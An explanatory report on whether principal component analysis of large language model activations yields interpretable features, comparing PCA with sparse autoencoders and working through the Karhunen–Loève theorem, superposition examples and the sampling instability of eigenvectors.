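# Can principal components serve as interpretable features of large language models?

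## Activations, directions and what would count as a feature

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. To make each prediction, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at every layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. One of their simplest tools is principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that takes many such lists and finds the directions along which they vary most. It is far from obvious whether people can interpret these directions as the concepts the model works with.

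### The residual stream

The list of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token is an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, much of the research looks at one place in particular, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that the model looks up for that token at the start) and the outputs of all previous layers. A layer usually has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Leaving out some rescaling, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update in two lines:

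x_mid = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

So a layer can only add to the stream. To erase something, it has to add the negative.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their activation vectors have 512 and 1,024 numbers respectively, and the length can reach tens of thousands in large models. The individual numbers have no special status, because every layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it linearly. An engineer could rotate the whole stream, rotate all the matrices that touch it to match, and the model would behave identically, even though the 37th number of an activation would now represent something else. Anyone looking for meaning in the stream therefore needs a criterion other than the coordinate axes for picking directions.

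Reading an activation along a direction means taking their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For example, reading the activation (5, 6) along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 5 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8. Each neuron in an MLP block also takes the dot product of the stream with its weights before applying a nonlinear function, so a later neuron can read whatever lies along a direction in a single step.

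### Concepts as directions

Most of this research rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The idea is older than transformers. In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" lands near "queen", which suggests a direction for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

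It is not settled how far this holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form (all the features a network uses are directions) from a weak form (some are). The strong form has clear counterexamples, and the weak form is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a failed case was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues want every claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. A small model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why naming the feature matters. Linear readouts of its activations were 62–75% accurate when researchers trained them to tell black stones from white, but 99% accurate when the categories were "mine" and "yours". The directions were already there, but the first guess at the concept was wrong. PCA produces the directions first, and the analyst then has to guess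 what they represent.

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried three. In an example of theirs that matters a good deal for PCA, "cat" and "car" are two features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" look like mixtures of features. All four are valid directions, and the two mixtures span the same plane as the two features.

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Sometimes a unit is polysemantic only because the axes are badly chosen. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features that lie along two neurons are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds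 to both features, but the features are still perpendicular, and rotating them back makes each neuron respond to only one again. If all polysemanticity were like this, the right set of perpendicular axes would remove it, and PCA produces perpendicular axes.

Superposition is a harder problem for PCA. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. PCA's axes are perpendicular, so they cannot give every feature an axis of its own. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, two features, each either 0 or 1, share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. If the features are rarely on together, the sign of h nearly always shows which one is on. When both are on, h is 0, the same as when both are off. A decoder with a threshold recovers almost all the information as the features become rarer, whereas the best linear readout never explains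 more than half of either feature's variance.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known attempt to undo superposition and the main alternative to PCA in this report. An SAE is a small network trained on stored activations. Its encoder takes the dot product of an activation with each direction in a large learned dictionary, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. Its decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by the resulting value and adds up the products. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, where x is the activation, x̂ its reconstruction and c the list of values. The second term pushes most of the values to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. On average, fewer than 300 features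 were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance.

### How PCA picks its directions

PCA also rebuilds activations from a set of directions, but it has no sparsity term, and it never returns more directions than there are dimensions. The procedure is short:

1. Collect the activations at one layer for many tokens.
2. Compute their mean and subtract it from each.
3. Form the covariance matrix, which holds, for every pair of coordinates, the average product of the two centred values.
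4. Find the eigenvectors of that matrix, the directions that it stretches without turning. The stretching factor, or eigenvalue, equals the variance of the activations along that direction.
5. Rank the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. The first is PC1, the next PC2, and so on.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that the sample had four tokens.

| Token | Activation | After subtracting the mean (3, 4) | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 |
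| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (5, 6) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 |
| B | (1, 2) | (−2, −2) | −2.83 | 0 |
| C | (4, 3) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| D | (2, 5) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.41 |

Each coordinate has variance (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5, and the covariance between them is (4 + 4 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 1.5. The covariance matrix therefore has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). It maps (1, 1) to (4, 4) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so these are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 4 and 1. Scaled to length 1, PC1 is (0.71, 0.71) and PC2 is (0.71, −0.71). PC1 accounts for 4/5 of the total variance. Keeping only PC1 reconstructs A and B exactly but replaces C and D with the mean, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 20%. By the Karhunen–Loève theorem, no other single direction gives a lower FVU.

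Scores can be negative, so a component has two ends. A description of PC1 has to cover both what A has and what B has, whereas an SAE feature is either off or on to some degree. The result of PCA also depends on the units. Multiplying the second coordinate in the table by 10 makes PC1 point almost straight along it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that PCA needs an inner product (a way of measuring lengths and angles) to rank directions by variance. The difference between the mean activations of two groups of texts can be computed without one.

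The five steps choose components to minimize error, without using any information about what the text is about or what later layers do with the activation. The largest components therefore need not be meaningful or matter most to later layers. For example, a layer with large weights along PC40 and tiny ones along PC1 would respond mostly to PC40. The large components are still easy to compute, and activations differ most from token to token along them, so a later layer with roughly equal weights in all directions would get most of its varying input from them.

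### Four tests

To settle this one needs a standard that does not mention variance. Bricken and colleagues checked five claims about each feature that they examined closely: that it is active almost only in the supposed context, that it is usually active there, that it has fitting effects on the output, that it is not simply a neuron, and that a similar feature exists in another model. The claim about neurons matters little in the residual stream, where the coordinate axes are arbitrary anyway. The others, together with the demand for a description in words, boil down to four tests:

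1. Prediction: a short description predicts the direction's scores on new text.
2. Specificity: the direction responds to one thing.
3. Intervention: changing the score changes the model's behaviour as the description predicts.
4. Recurrence: another sample or another run finds the direction again.

A direction has to pass all four to count as an interpretable feature. A method can easily do well on some and badly on others.

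**Prediction.** Doing this by hand for thousands of directions is impractical, so researchers have automated it, following *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). A language model reads snippets of text on which the unit is active and writes a short explanation. A model then uses the explanation to predict the activation at every token of other snippets, without seeing the true activations. The unit's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Cunningham and colleagues scored SAE features in an early layer of a Pythia model. The feature explained as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" got 0.55, and the one explained as "actions performed by a subject or object" got −0.11. In two newer variants, the model makes judgements instead of predicting numbers. In detection, it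 judges whether a passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing, whether certain marked tokens fit the explanation.

There are reasons to doubt these scores. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that the choice of corpus, the random draw of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation together affected scores more than the type of SAE did. On three of their four metrics, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another at about the rate expected by chance, or less. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 SAE features of GPT-2 small and found that a rule that ignores the explanation and only checks whether the middle token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.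 (Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, but a rule that only counts the marks, and so does not depend on their positions, still reaches 0.969.) Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. A comparison between PCA and another method is therefore informative only if both went through the same pipeline, preferably alongside a control such as random directions or shuffled explanations.

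**Specificity.** A good prediction score does not guarantee specificity, because a description that lists unrelated things can predict a polysemantic unit's activations very well. Among the five examples that Cunningham and colleagues list, the highest score, 0.57, belongs to a feature described as "the number '5'" plus weaker activity on personal names and some nouns. Bricken and colleagues measured specificity directly for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. The feature misses some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-", on which a different feature is active. This incomplete coverage is a much milder fault than responding to both Korean and HTTP requests.

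**Intervention.** Lee and colleagues distinguish between a representation that exists and one that the rest of the model uses, and only an intervention can establish use. The simplest kind is ablation, which removes the direction's contribution. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic-script feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, as it should. Activation patching is more refined. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to somebody, where the model ought to continue with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in Bob's place and saved the scores. Then they ran the original sentence and, at one layer, swapped in the saved scores along a few chosen directions:

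x′ = x + Σ (saved score − original score) × direction

The closer the output comes to the one for the Vanessa sentence, the more of the relevant information those directions carry. The formula works for both principal components and SAE features, so it allows a direct comparison.

Any large enough change to the activations will alter the output somehow, so a description is supported only if the output changes in the way it predicts. Many descriptions fail this test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy".

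**Recurrence.** Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the counterpart of the Arabic-script feature. The best match's activations correlated with the original's at 0.91 over about 41 million tokens. They compared activations on the same text because the coordinates of two separately trained models do not correspond. SAE features do not always recur, however. Van der Ben and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs learned different features from identical data when only the random seed changed. PCA should have an advantage here because it has no random starting point, so its components can vary only with the text sample and the model. But recurrence is weak evidence by itself, because a mixture like "cat − car" could also recur every time.

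### One axis or a whole subspace

The four tests apply to a single direction, but several directions can be readable together even when none is readable alone. Language models represent the months of the year on roughly a circle, and Yao and colleagues use this case to show that a feature can need a plane rather than a single direction. If the months are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, an axis through January gives February and December the same score, 0.87. The perpendicular axis, through April, separates those two but gives February and June the same score, 0.5. The two scores together always identify the month. Any other pair of perpendicular axes in the plane would work as well, so it would be a mistake to look for a meaning in one axis alone.

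The plane for "cat" and "car", by contrast, does contain two directions worth naming. PCA finds this plane but may return "cat + car" and "cat − car" as its axes instead of "cat" and "car".

Many results about PCA concern the subspace that the components span rather than the individual axes. In their work on transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues ran PCA on the token embeddings of large models and found most of the variance in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other layers to write to. This finding is useful whether or not any individual component is interpretable.

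## What the Karhunen–Loève theorem proves

The claim that PCA gives the best axes rests on a theorem about reconstruction error. The method for lists of numbers came first. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace it to Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling, who published in 1901 and 1933. Kosambi (1943), in *Statistics in function space*, extended the idea to random functions, and Kari Karhunen and Michel Loève did the same independently soon afterwards. The theorem's name usually refers to the version for functions, so we start with that.

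### Random functions

Take a quantity X_t that varies randomly over an interval of t, such as the temperature over a day, with a new curve every day. Alexanderian (2015), in *A brief note on the Karhunen-Loève expansion*, proves the theorem under three conditions. X_t has mean zero for every t (if it does not, one subtracts the mean), its average square is finite, and the average squared difference between X_t and X_{t+ε} shrinks to zero as ε does. The covariance function k(s,t) is the average of X_s × X_t over all the curves. It defines an operator K, which turns one function u into another:

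(Ku)(s) = ∫ k(s,t) u(t) dt

An eigenfunction of K is a function e that the operator only multiplies by a number λ, so it corresponds to an eigenvector of a covariance matrix. The theorem states that there is an orthonormal basis of eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, … in which

X_t = z₁e₁(t) + z₂e₂(t) + …, where z_i = ∫ X_t e_i(t) dt.

The scores z_i are random numbers with mean 0 and variance λ_i, and no two of them are correlated. Two different scores are uncorrelated because the average of z_i z_j equals ∫ e_i(s) (Ke_j)(s) ds = λ_j ∫ e_i(s) e_j(s) ds, which is zero when i ≠ j since the functions e_i are orthonormal.

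It is harder to show that the infinite sum really adds up to X_t, and this is where Mercer's theorem of 1909 comes in. It states that a continuous covariance function is itself a sum over the eigenfunctions:

k(s,t) = λ₁e₁(s)e₁(t) + λ₂e₂(s)e₂(t) + …

Mercer's sum converges uniformly, so one bound on the remaining error holds for all s and t. Alexanderian shows that the average squared error at t after n terms of the expansion of X_t is k(t,t) minus the first n terms of Mercer's sum with s = t, so it goes to zero as n grows. The integral of k(t,t) over the interval is the total variance, and Rademacher (2026) notes in *Sobolev-Mercer Expansions and Applications to Stochastic Processes* that this total equals the sum of the eigenvalues. A component's share of the variance is therefore its eigenvalue divided by that sum.

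Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, is a classic example. On the interval from 0 to 1, its eigenfunctions are sine waves. The first is a quarter of a wave, rising from 0 to its peak at the end of the interval, and it accounts for 81% of the total variance. The second accounts for another 9%. Yet a random walk is a sum of many small independent steps, none of which looks like a sine wave. So in this example, the best axes for rebuilding the data do not resemble the parts that produced them.

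### From functions to activations

An activation has d numbers instead of a continuous curve. The coordinate index 1, …, d takes the place of t, sums take the place of integrals, and the covariance matrix C takes the place of K. (The position of a token in the text plays no part here. The randomness comes from which token one happens to draw.) With the mean already subtracted, the expansion of an activation x is

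x = z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + z_d e_d, where z_i = e_i · x.

In finite dimensions, convergence is no longer an issue, and Mercer's theorem reduces to the fact that a covariance matrix is a sum of terms λ_i e_i e_iᵀ. Any d perpendicular unit vectors reconstruct x exactly if all the terms are kept. The eigenvectors are special only because their scores are uncorrelated and because dropping the last terms gives the smallest mean squared error for the number of terms kept.

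### Why the top eigenvectors leave the least error

Among all k-dimensional subspaces, the one spanned by e₁, …, e_k gives the lowest average squared error. *Approximations in Bases*, a chapter of Stéphane Mallat's signal-processing textbook, proves this using only school geometry and some bookkeeping. Let h₁, …, h_k be any k perpendicular unit vectors, and let x̂ be the projection of x onto their span.

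1. The error x − x̂ is perpendicular to x̂, so by Pythagoras ‖x − x̂‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖x̂‖². On average over tokens, the error is therefore the total variance minus the variance kept. The total is the same for all axes, so the least error goes with the most variance kept.
2. The variance along a unit vector h is hᵀCh. Writing h in terms of the eigenvectors turns this into (h · e₁)²λ₁ + … + (h · e_d)²λ_d.
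3. Adding this up over the k axes gives a variance kept of q₁λ₁ + … + q_dλ_d, where q_i = (h₁ · e_i)² + … + (h_k · e_i)².
4. Each q_i is the squared length of the projection of e_i onto the subspace, so it lies between 0 and 1. Together the q_i add up to k, because each of the k axes has length 1 and contributes exactly 1 to the sum.
5. Choosing axes thus amounts to spending a budget of k on the eigenvalues, with at most 1 on each. The best one can do is to spend 1 on each of the k largest, which keeps λ₁ + … + λ_k. The top k eigenvectors do exactly that.

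Subtracting λ₁ + … + λ_k from the variance kept makes step 5 formal. Because the q_i add up to k, the difference is a sum of terms (λ_i − λ_k)(q_i − 1) for i up to k and (λ_i − λ_k)q_i for larger i. None of these terms is positive, so the variance kept is at most λ₁ + … + λ_k.

Suppose that there are four dimensions, with eigenvalues 5, 3, 1 and 1, and that one keeps two axes. The total variance is 10.

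| Axes kept | q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄ | Variance kept | FVU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e₁ and e₂ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 20% |
| (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 20% |
| e₁ and (e₂ + e₃)/√2 | 1, ½, ½, 0 | 7 | 30% |
| e₃ and e₄ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 80% |

The top two rows have the same error because they span the same plane. For a fixed k, then, the theorem determines a subspace but not the axes inside it. Requiring the smallest possible error for every k at once singles out e₁ and e₂. If one keeps a single axis, e₁ leaves 50% of the variance unexplained, while (e₁ + e₂)/√2 leaves 60%. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that the solutions are nested, meaning that the best subspace with k + 1 dimensions is the best one with k dimensions plus one more axis. This is convenient for compression, since one can decide later how many components to keep, but it is hard to see why the concepts in a language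 model should come in such an order.

The proof also rules out improving on PCA by computing the k coefficients nonlinearly. If every reconstruction is the mean plus a combination of k fixed directions, it lies in a flat k-dimensional space, and the closest point to x in that space is the projection of x. To achieve a lower error than PCA at the same k, a method has to choose k directions for each input from a larger set, or let the reconstructions lie on a curved surface.

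### Linear autoencoders

Neural networks can learn the same subspace. A linear autoencoder multiplies x by a matrix B to get k numbers in the hidden layer, then multiplies those by a matrix A to get d numbers again. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, analysed how this network trains on squared error. If the covariance matrix has full rank and no repeated eigenvalues, every minimum gives the same overall map AB, which is the projection onto the top k eigenvectors. Projections onto other sets of k eigenvectors are saddle points, where some small change to the weights still lowers the error. For example, with four dimensions and two hidden units, there are six pairs of eigenvectors, and only the projection onto the top pair is a minimum.

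Minimizing the error does not determine the weights of the individual hidden units, because for any invertible k × k matrix G, replacing A by AG and B by G⁻¹B leaves the output unchanged. Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end up with a G that looks rather random. They thought this was the main reason why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA, and why the work seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) adds that minimizing squared error does not force the learned directions to be perpendicular. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, gives a method for recovering the principal components from the trained weights.

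So a network can reach the lowest possible error while each of its hidden units is an arbitrary mixture of principal components. Anyone interpreting those units one by one would be interpreting an accident of training. PCA avoids this by ranking directions by variance, and an SAE avoids it by penalising nonzero values. Both requirements go beyond accurate reconstruction and need to be judged separately.

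### The assumptions

The proof relies on four things:

- a single set of k axes for all tokens
- squared error as the measure of damage
- a given inner product
- the mean and the covariance of the activations, and no other fact about them.

Squared error gives great weight to rare, large deviations. Suppose that along one direction half of all tokens are at +3 and half at −3, and that along a second direction 999 tokens out of 1,000 are at 0 and the remaining one is at 100. The variance is 9 along the first direction and 9.99 along the second, so PCA would rank the second higher even though it separates only one token in a thousand from the rest.

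The optimal axes also depend on the inner product. Rademacher measures the distance between two functions by their slopes as well as their values, and gets different optimal axes for the same random process.

PCA uses only the mean and covariance of the data, which is partly a strength. Jolliffe and Cadima stress that PCA as a descriptive tool needs no assumption about the data's distribution, so nobody has to check whether activations follow a bell curve before using it. But PCA also cannot distinguish between datasets with the same covariance. The four tokens in the previous section's worked example form a cross, with two tokens on each line. A smooth elliptical cloud (a Gaussian distribution) with the same covariance has the same two components but contains no cross. For Gaussian data, the components are natural axes because they are the axes of the ellipse, and their scores are statistically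 independent. For other data, the theorem guarantees only that the scores are uncorrelated, which is a weaker property.

*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data that demonstrate this limit. One direction dominates the covariance, and a second, hidden direction does not show up in it. A nonlinear autoencoder can learn the hidden direction, while a linear one learns the dominant direction and overlaps with the hidden one no more than a random direction would.

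Neither PCA nor the proof uses meaning or later layers, and neither favors descriptions with few terms. The theorem is therefore not evidence that PC1 is a concept.

### A vector with a single 1

Of the four requirements, having one fixed set of axes may be the most important for interpretability. Suppose a vector has N entries, one of which is 1 and the rest 0, and the 1 is equally likely to be in any position. Bénichou and Saito call this the spike process in *Sparsity vs. Statistical Independence in Adaptive Signal Representations*. A token's identity has this form before a language model looks up its embedding, with N as the vocabulary size, although some tokens are much more common than others.

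Each entry has variance 1/N − 1/N². Two entries are never 1 at the same time, so their covariance is −1/N². Multiplying the covariance matrix by the vector of all ones gives zero, because the entries of every sample add up to 1. Multiplying it by any vector whose entries add up to zero gives the same vector times 1/N. The matrix therefore has N − 1 eigenvalues of 1/N and one of 0.

With N = 100, there are 99 eigenvalues of 0.01, for a total variance of 0.99. The best ten components keep 0.10 of this and leave 89.9% unexplained, and it takes 95 components to get the FVU below 5%. Keeping the same ten plain coordinates for all samples gives an FVU of 90.0%, so PCA does better, as the theorem guarantees, but only by a tenth of a percentage point. If the coordinate can instead be chosen separately for each sample, one term is enough to describe each sample exactly, for example a 1 at place 37.

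Choosing the best principal components separately for each sample does not always reduce the error. In one valid set of components for N = 100, every entry is +0.1 or −0.1. Apart from the all-ones vector, each component is positive at 50 places and negative at the other 50. Every sample then has a score of +0.1 or −0.1 on each of these 99 components. Because the scores are all the same size, the best ten components for a given sample leave as much error as a fixed ten. If the places were concepts, each component would respond equally strongly to all hundred, which is the worst possible result on the test of specificity. Bénichou and Saito conclude that the Karhunen–Loève basis is "not useful for this process", which they attribute to the process being highly non-Gaussian. They also show that no orthonormal basis describes the samples more sparsely than the standard coordinates.

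PCA can mix features even when no eigenvalues are tied. The 99 equal eigenvalues in the example leave PCA free to return almost any axes, whereas if there are many places and some are clearly more common than others, the components lie close to the plain coordinates. But suppose N = 2 and the places are "cat" and "car", with exactly one of them on at a time. The eigenvalues are ½ and 0, and PC1 is (0.71, −0.71). PC1 accounts for all of the variance, so it compresses two numbers into one without loss, but it mixes the two features as "cat − car".

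### Fixed axes or a choice for each input

In signal processing, this is the distinction between linear and nonlinear approximation. A linear approximation uses the same k basis vectors, chosen in advance, for every signal. A nonlinear approximation keeps the k largest coefficients of each signal, so different signals can use different vectors. The Karhunen–Loève theorem is only about linear approximation.

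*Approximations in Bases* gives an example in which the principal components keep more variance than the same number of fixed coordinates, but do worse than coordinates chosen separately for each signal. Each signal consists of a +1 next to a −1, at a random position on a circle of P points. The principal components are the waves of a Fourier basis, and the wave with frequency m has eigenvalue (4/P) sin²(πm/P). For P = 100, the ten largest eigenvalues add up to about 20% of the total variance, twice what ten fixed positions would keep. But two positions are enough to describe any signal exactly if they are chosen after seeing it. Choosing the waves after seeing the signal helps little, because every signal spreads over many waves.

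Less artificial signals show the same effect. For a signal that is smooth apart from a few jumps, the chapter compares a fixed set of wavelets (short, localised waves) with a set chosen to suit the signal. The chosen set's error is 17 times smaller because its fine wavelets are placed where the jumps are. *Nonlinear Approximation of Random Functions* (Cohen and D'Ales, 1997) analyses random functions that are smooth except at isolated points. It shows that choosing wavelets for each function gives the best possible mean squared error, and that no linear method matches it, not even the Karhunen–Loève basis, which is the best linear method.

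Counting terms makes the nonlinear approach look somewhat more compact than it is, because we also have to record which terms we picked. In the example with 100 places, recording the place takes almost 7 bits, and recording the value takes none because it is always 1. A fixed set of components needs no such labels. These extra bits matter for compression, but the label is the interesting part for interpretation, because researchers would like to be able to say things like "place 37 is on" about an activation.

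SAEs apply the nonlinear approach to language models, with a learned dictionary in place of wavelets. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast SAEs with autoencoders that have a narrow hidden layer. The narrow kind works much like PCA, because it has to explain as much variance as possible using the same few dimensions for every input. An SAE uses a few of many directions for each input, on the reasoning that a dataset covers very many concepts but a single sentence involves only a few. If each activation is built from a few of many concept directions, PCA minimises the wrong quantity for finding those concepts, however well it compresses the activations.

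The case for PCA is better if activations are close to Gaussian. Cohen and D'Ales note that for Gaussian data, the same basis is best whether one fixes the axes in advance or chooses among them for each input. When the data cluster around a few directions, the best basis can differ between the two cases. Their example is a two-dimensional, cross-shaped cloud whose arms do not line up with the principal components. PC1 is still the best single axis for all the points together, but the arms are the better pair of axes if each point may use whichever is closer. One cannot locate the arms from the covariance matrix alone.

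## When the basis is unique and when it is not

Two researchers who apply PCA to the same layer of the same model can get different components, even though PCA has no random starting point. Some of the differences are trivial, but others determine whether it makes sense to ask what a particular component, such as PC7, represents.

### Signs and ties

If e is an eigenvector of length 1, so is −e, and the details of the algorithm determine which one the software returns. Flipping the sign of a component flips the sign of every score, so a component with French text at its positive end in one run may have it at the negative end in the next. This is harmless as long as nobody treats "positive" as meaningful. Anyone comparing two runs should ignore the sign of the dot product between components, and anyone steering a model by adding PC3 to its activations should first check which way PC3 points.

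Ties between eigenvalues make the basis even less unique. If e₁ and e₂ share the eigenvalue λ, then C(ae₁ + be₂) = λ(ae₁ + be₂) for any numbers a and b, so every direction in their plane is an eigenvector. Any two perpendicular axes in the plane are equally valid principal components. The same is true of larger groups, such as the 99 equal eigenvalues of the vector with a single 1.

Exact ties rarely occur in a sample of real activations, but a symmetric representation such as the circle of months can come close. If all twelve months are equally common in the text, the variance is the same along every line through the centre, so any two perpendicular axes in the plane fit PCA's criterion equally well. If the text mentions January and July slightly more often than the other months, the variance is largest along the line through those two, and this line becomes PC1. The basis is then unique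 only because the text mentions these two months more often, and the model still represents the months in the same way.

Even a large difference in variance does not make the axes individually meaningful. *Empirical Orthogonal Functions* (Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues, 2009), a review of PCA in climate science, gives the example of a planet on an elliptical orbit. PC1 is unambiguously the long axis of the ellipse and PC2 the short one, but a theory of motion along the long axis alone would be a poor theory of orbits.

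### Near-ties and sampling noise

Researchers compute the covariance from a finite number of tokens. The result is an estimate Ĉ of the covariance C that unlimited text of the same kind would give, and its eigenvectors differ somewhat from those of C. A theorem that Davis and Kahan published in 1970 limits the difference. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that is easy to apply:

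sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / gap

Here θ is the angle between an estimated component and the true one, ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest factor by which the error matrix Ĉ − C can stretch a vector, and the gap is the distance from the component's true eigenvalue to the nearest other one. With true eigenvalues of 3 and 1 and an error of 0.1, sin θ is at most 0.1, so PC1 is off by less than 6 degrees. With eigenvalues of 1.00 and 0.99, the same error gives a bound of 20, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1.

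Yu and colleagues show that the bound's worst case can happen. With eigenvalues of 3 and 1, an error barely above 1 can turn PC1 by 90 degrees.

Climate scientists estimate the typical error with a rule that North and colleagues proposed in 1982. *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions* (Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace, 2005) restates the rule, giving the sampling error of an eigenvalue λ from N independent samples as about λ√(2/N). If neighbouring eigenvalues have overlapping errors, their components should be treated as a single group. For example, with eigenvalues of 1.00 and 0.99 and 10,000 independent tokens, the error is 1.00 × √(2/10,000), or about 0.014. This is larger than the gap of 0.01, so the sample is too small to tell the two components apart.

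Quadrelli and colleagues also give a formula for how much two components mix. If γ is the smaller eigenvalue divided by the larger, the components typically mix by an angle of √γ / ((1 − γ)√N) radians. The formula holds only while the result is well below 1. For larger values, the axes are essentially arbitrary.

| Ratio of eigenvalues γ | 100 samples | 10,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
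| 0.5 | 8.1° | 0.8° | 0.1° |
| 0.9 | arbitrary | 5.4° | 0.5° |
| 0.99 | arbitrary | arbitrary | 5.7° |

These angles account only for mixing between two components. A component in the middle of the ranking has close neighbours on both sides, and the errors add up. Quadrelli and colleagues therefore expect later components to be less certain than PC1, even when their nearest gap is as wide as PC1's.

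In practice, the gaps between successive eigenvalues usually narrow as well. If the eigenvalues fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the gap after the i-th eigenvalue would be roughly 1/i of that eigenvalue, and the error would drop below the gap only once N, the number of independent samples, exceeded about 2i². PC10 would need a few hundred samples and PC1000 about two million.

A million tokens can contain far fewer than a million independent samples. For monthly weather data, Quadrelli and colleagues replace N by N(1 − r²)/(1 + r²), where r is the correlation between one month and the next. At r = 0.8, 10,000 samples would count as about 2,200. The reduction can be much larger for text, because a document's topic persists across its tokens, while the correlation in weather fades with time. If 10,000 tokens come from ten documents, the sample contains only about ten independent values of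 a component that tracks the topic, and North's rule gives an error of √(2/10), or 45% of the eigenvalue. For a component that tracks commas, the effective number is probably much closer to 10,000. A few tokens from each of many documents therefore make a better sample than a few long documents, and a test of recurrence should split the sample by document.

North's rule also assumes roughly Gaussian scores, and rare, extreme scores increase the error. In the earlier example, two directions have variances of 9 and 9.99, and the larger variance comes from one token in 1,000 with a score of 100. A sample of 10,000 tokens contains about ten such tokens, give or take three. About a third of samples contain eight or fewer, and in those PC1 and PC2 swap order.

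### Subspaces can be stable when axes are not

Yu and colleagues' theorem also covers whole groups of components. For the subspace that a group spans, only the gaps between the group and the remaining eigenvalues count, and the gaps inside it drop out. Say the eigenvalues are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.20, and the error matrix stretches vectors by at most 0.02, a typical figure for 10,000 independent samples. For PC1 alone, the bound on the sine is 2 × 0.02 / 0.01 = 4, which is no bound at all. For the plane of PC1 and PC2, the gap is 0.79, and the bound works out at about 4 degrees. (The theorem multiplies the error by √2 here because the group has two members.)

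The reconstruction error at k components likewise depends only on the subspace they span. If the columns of a matrix V are the top k components, the reconstruction of a centred activation x is VVᵀx. Rotating the axes within the subspace by R replaces V with VR, and VR(VR)ᵀ = VRRᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ, so every token keeps the same reconstruction.

Minimizing the error for k components determines the individual axes only if we also require the least error at every smaller k. When the eigenvalues are 1.00 and 0.99, this requirement makes little difference, since PC1 keeps a variance of 1.00 and the diagonal (e₁ + e₂)/√2 keeps 0.995. It would be odd to interpret PC1 as a concept and the diagonal as a mere mixture because of a half-percent difference in variance.

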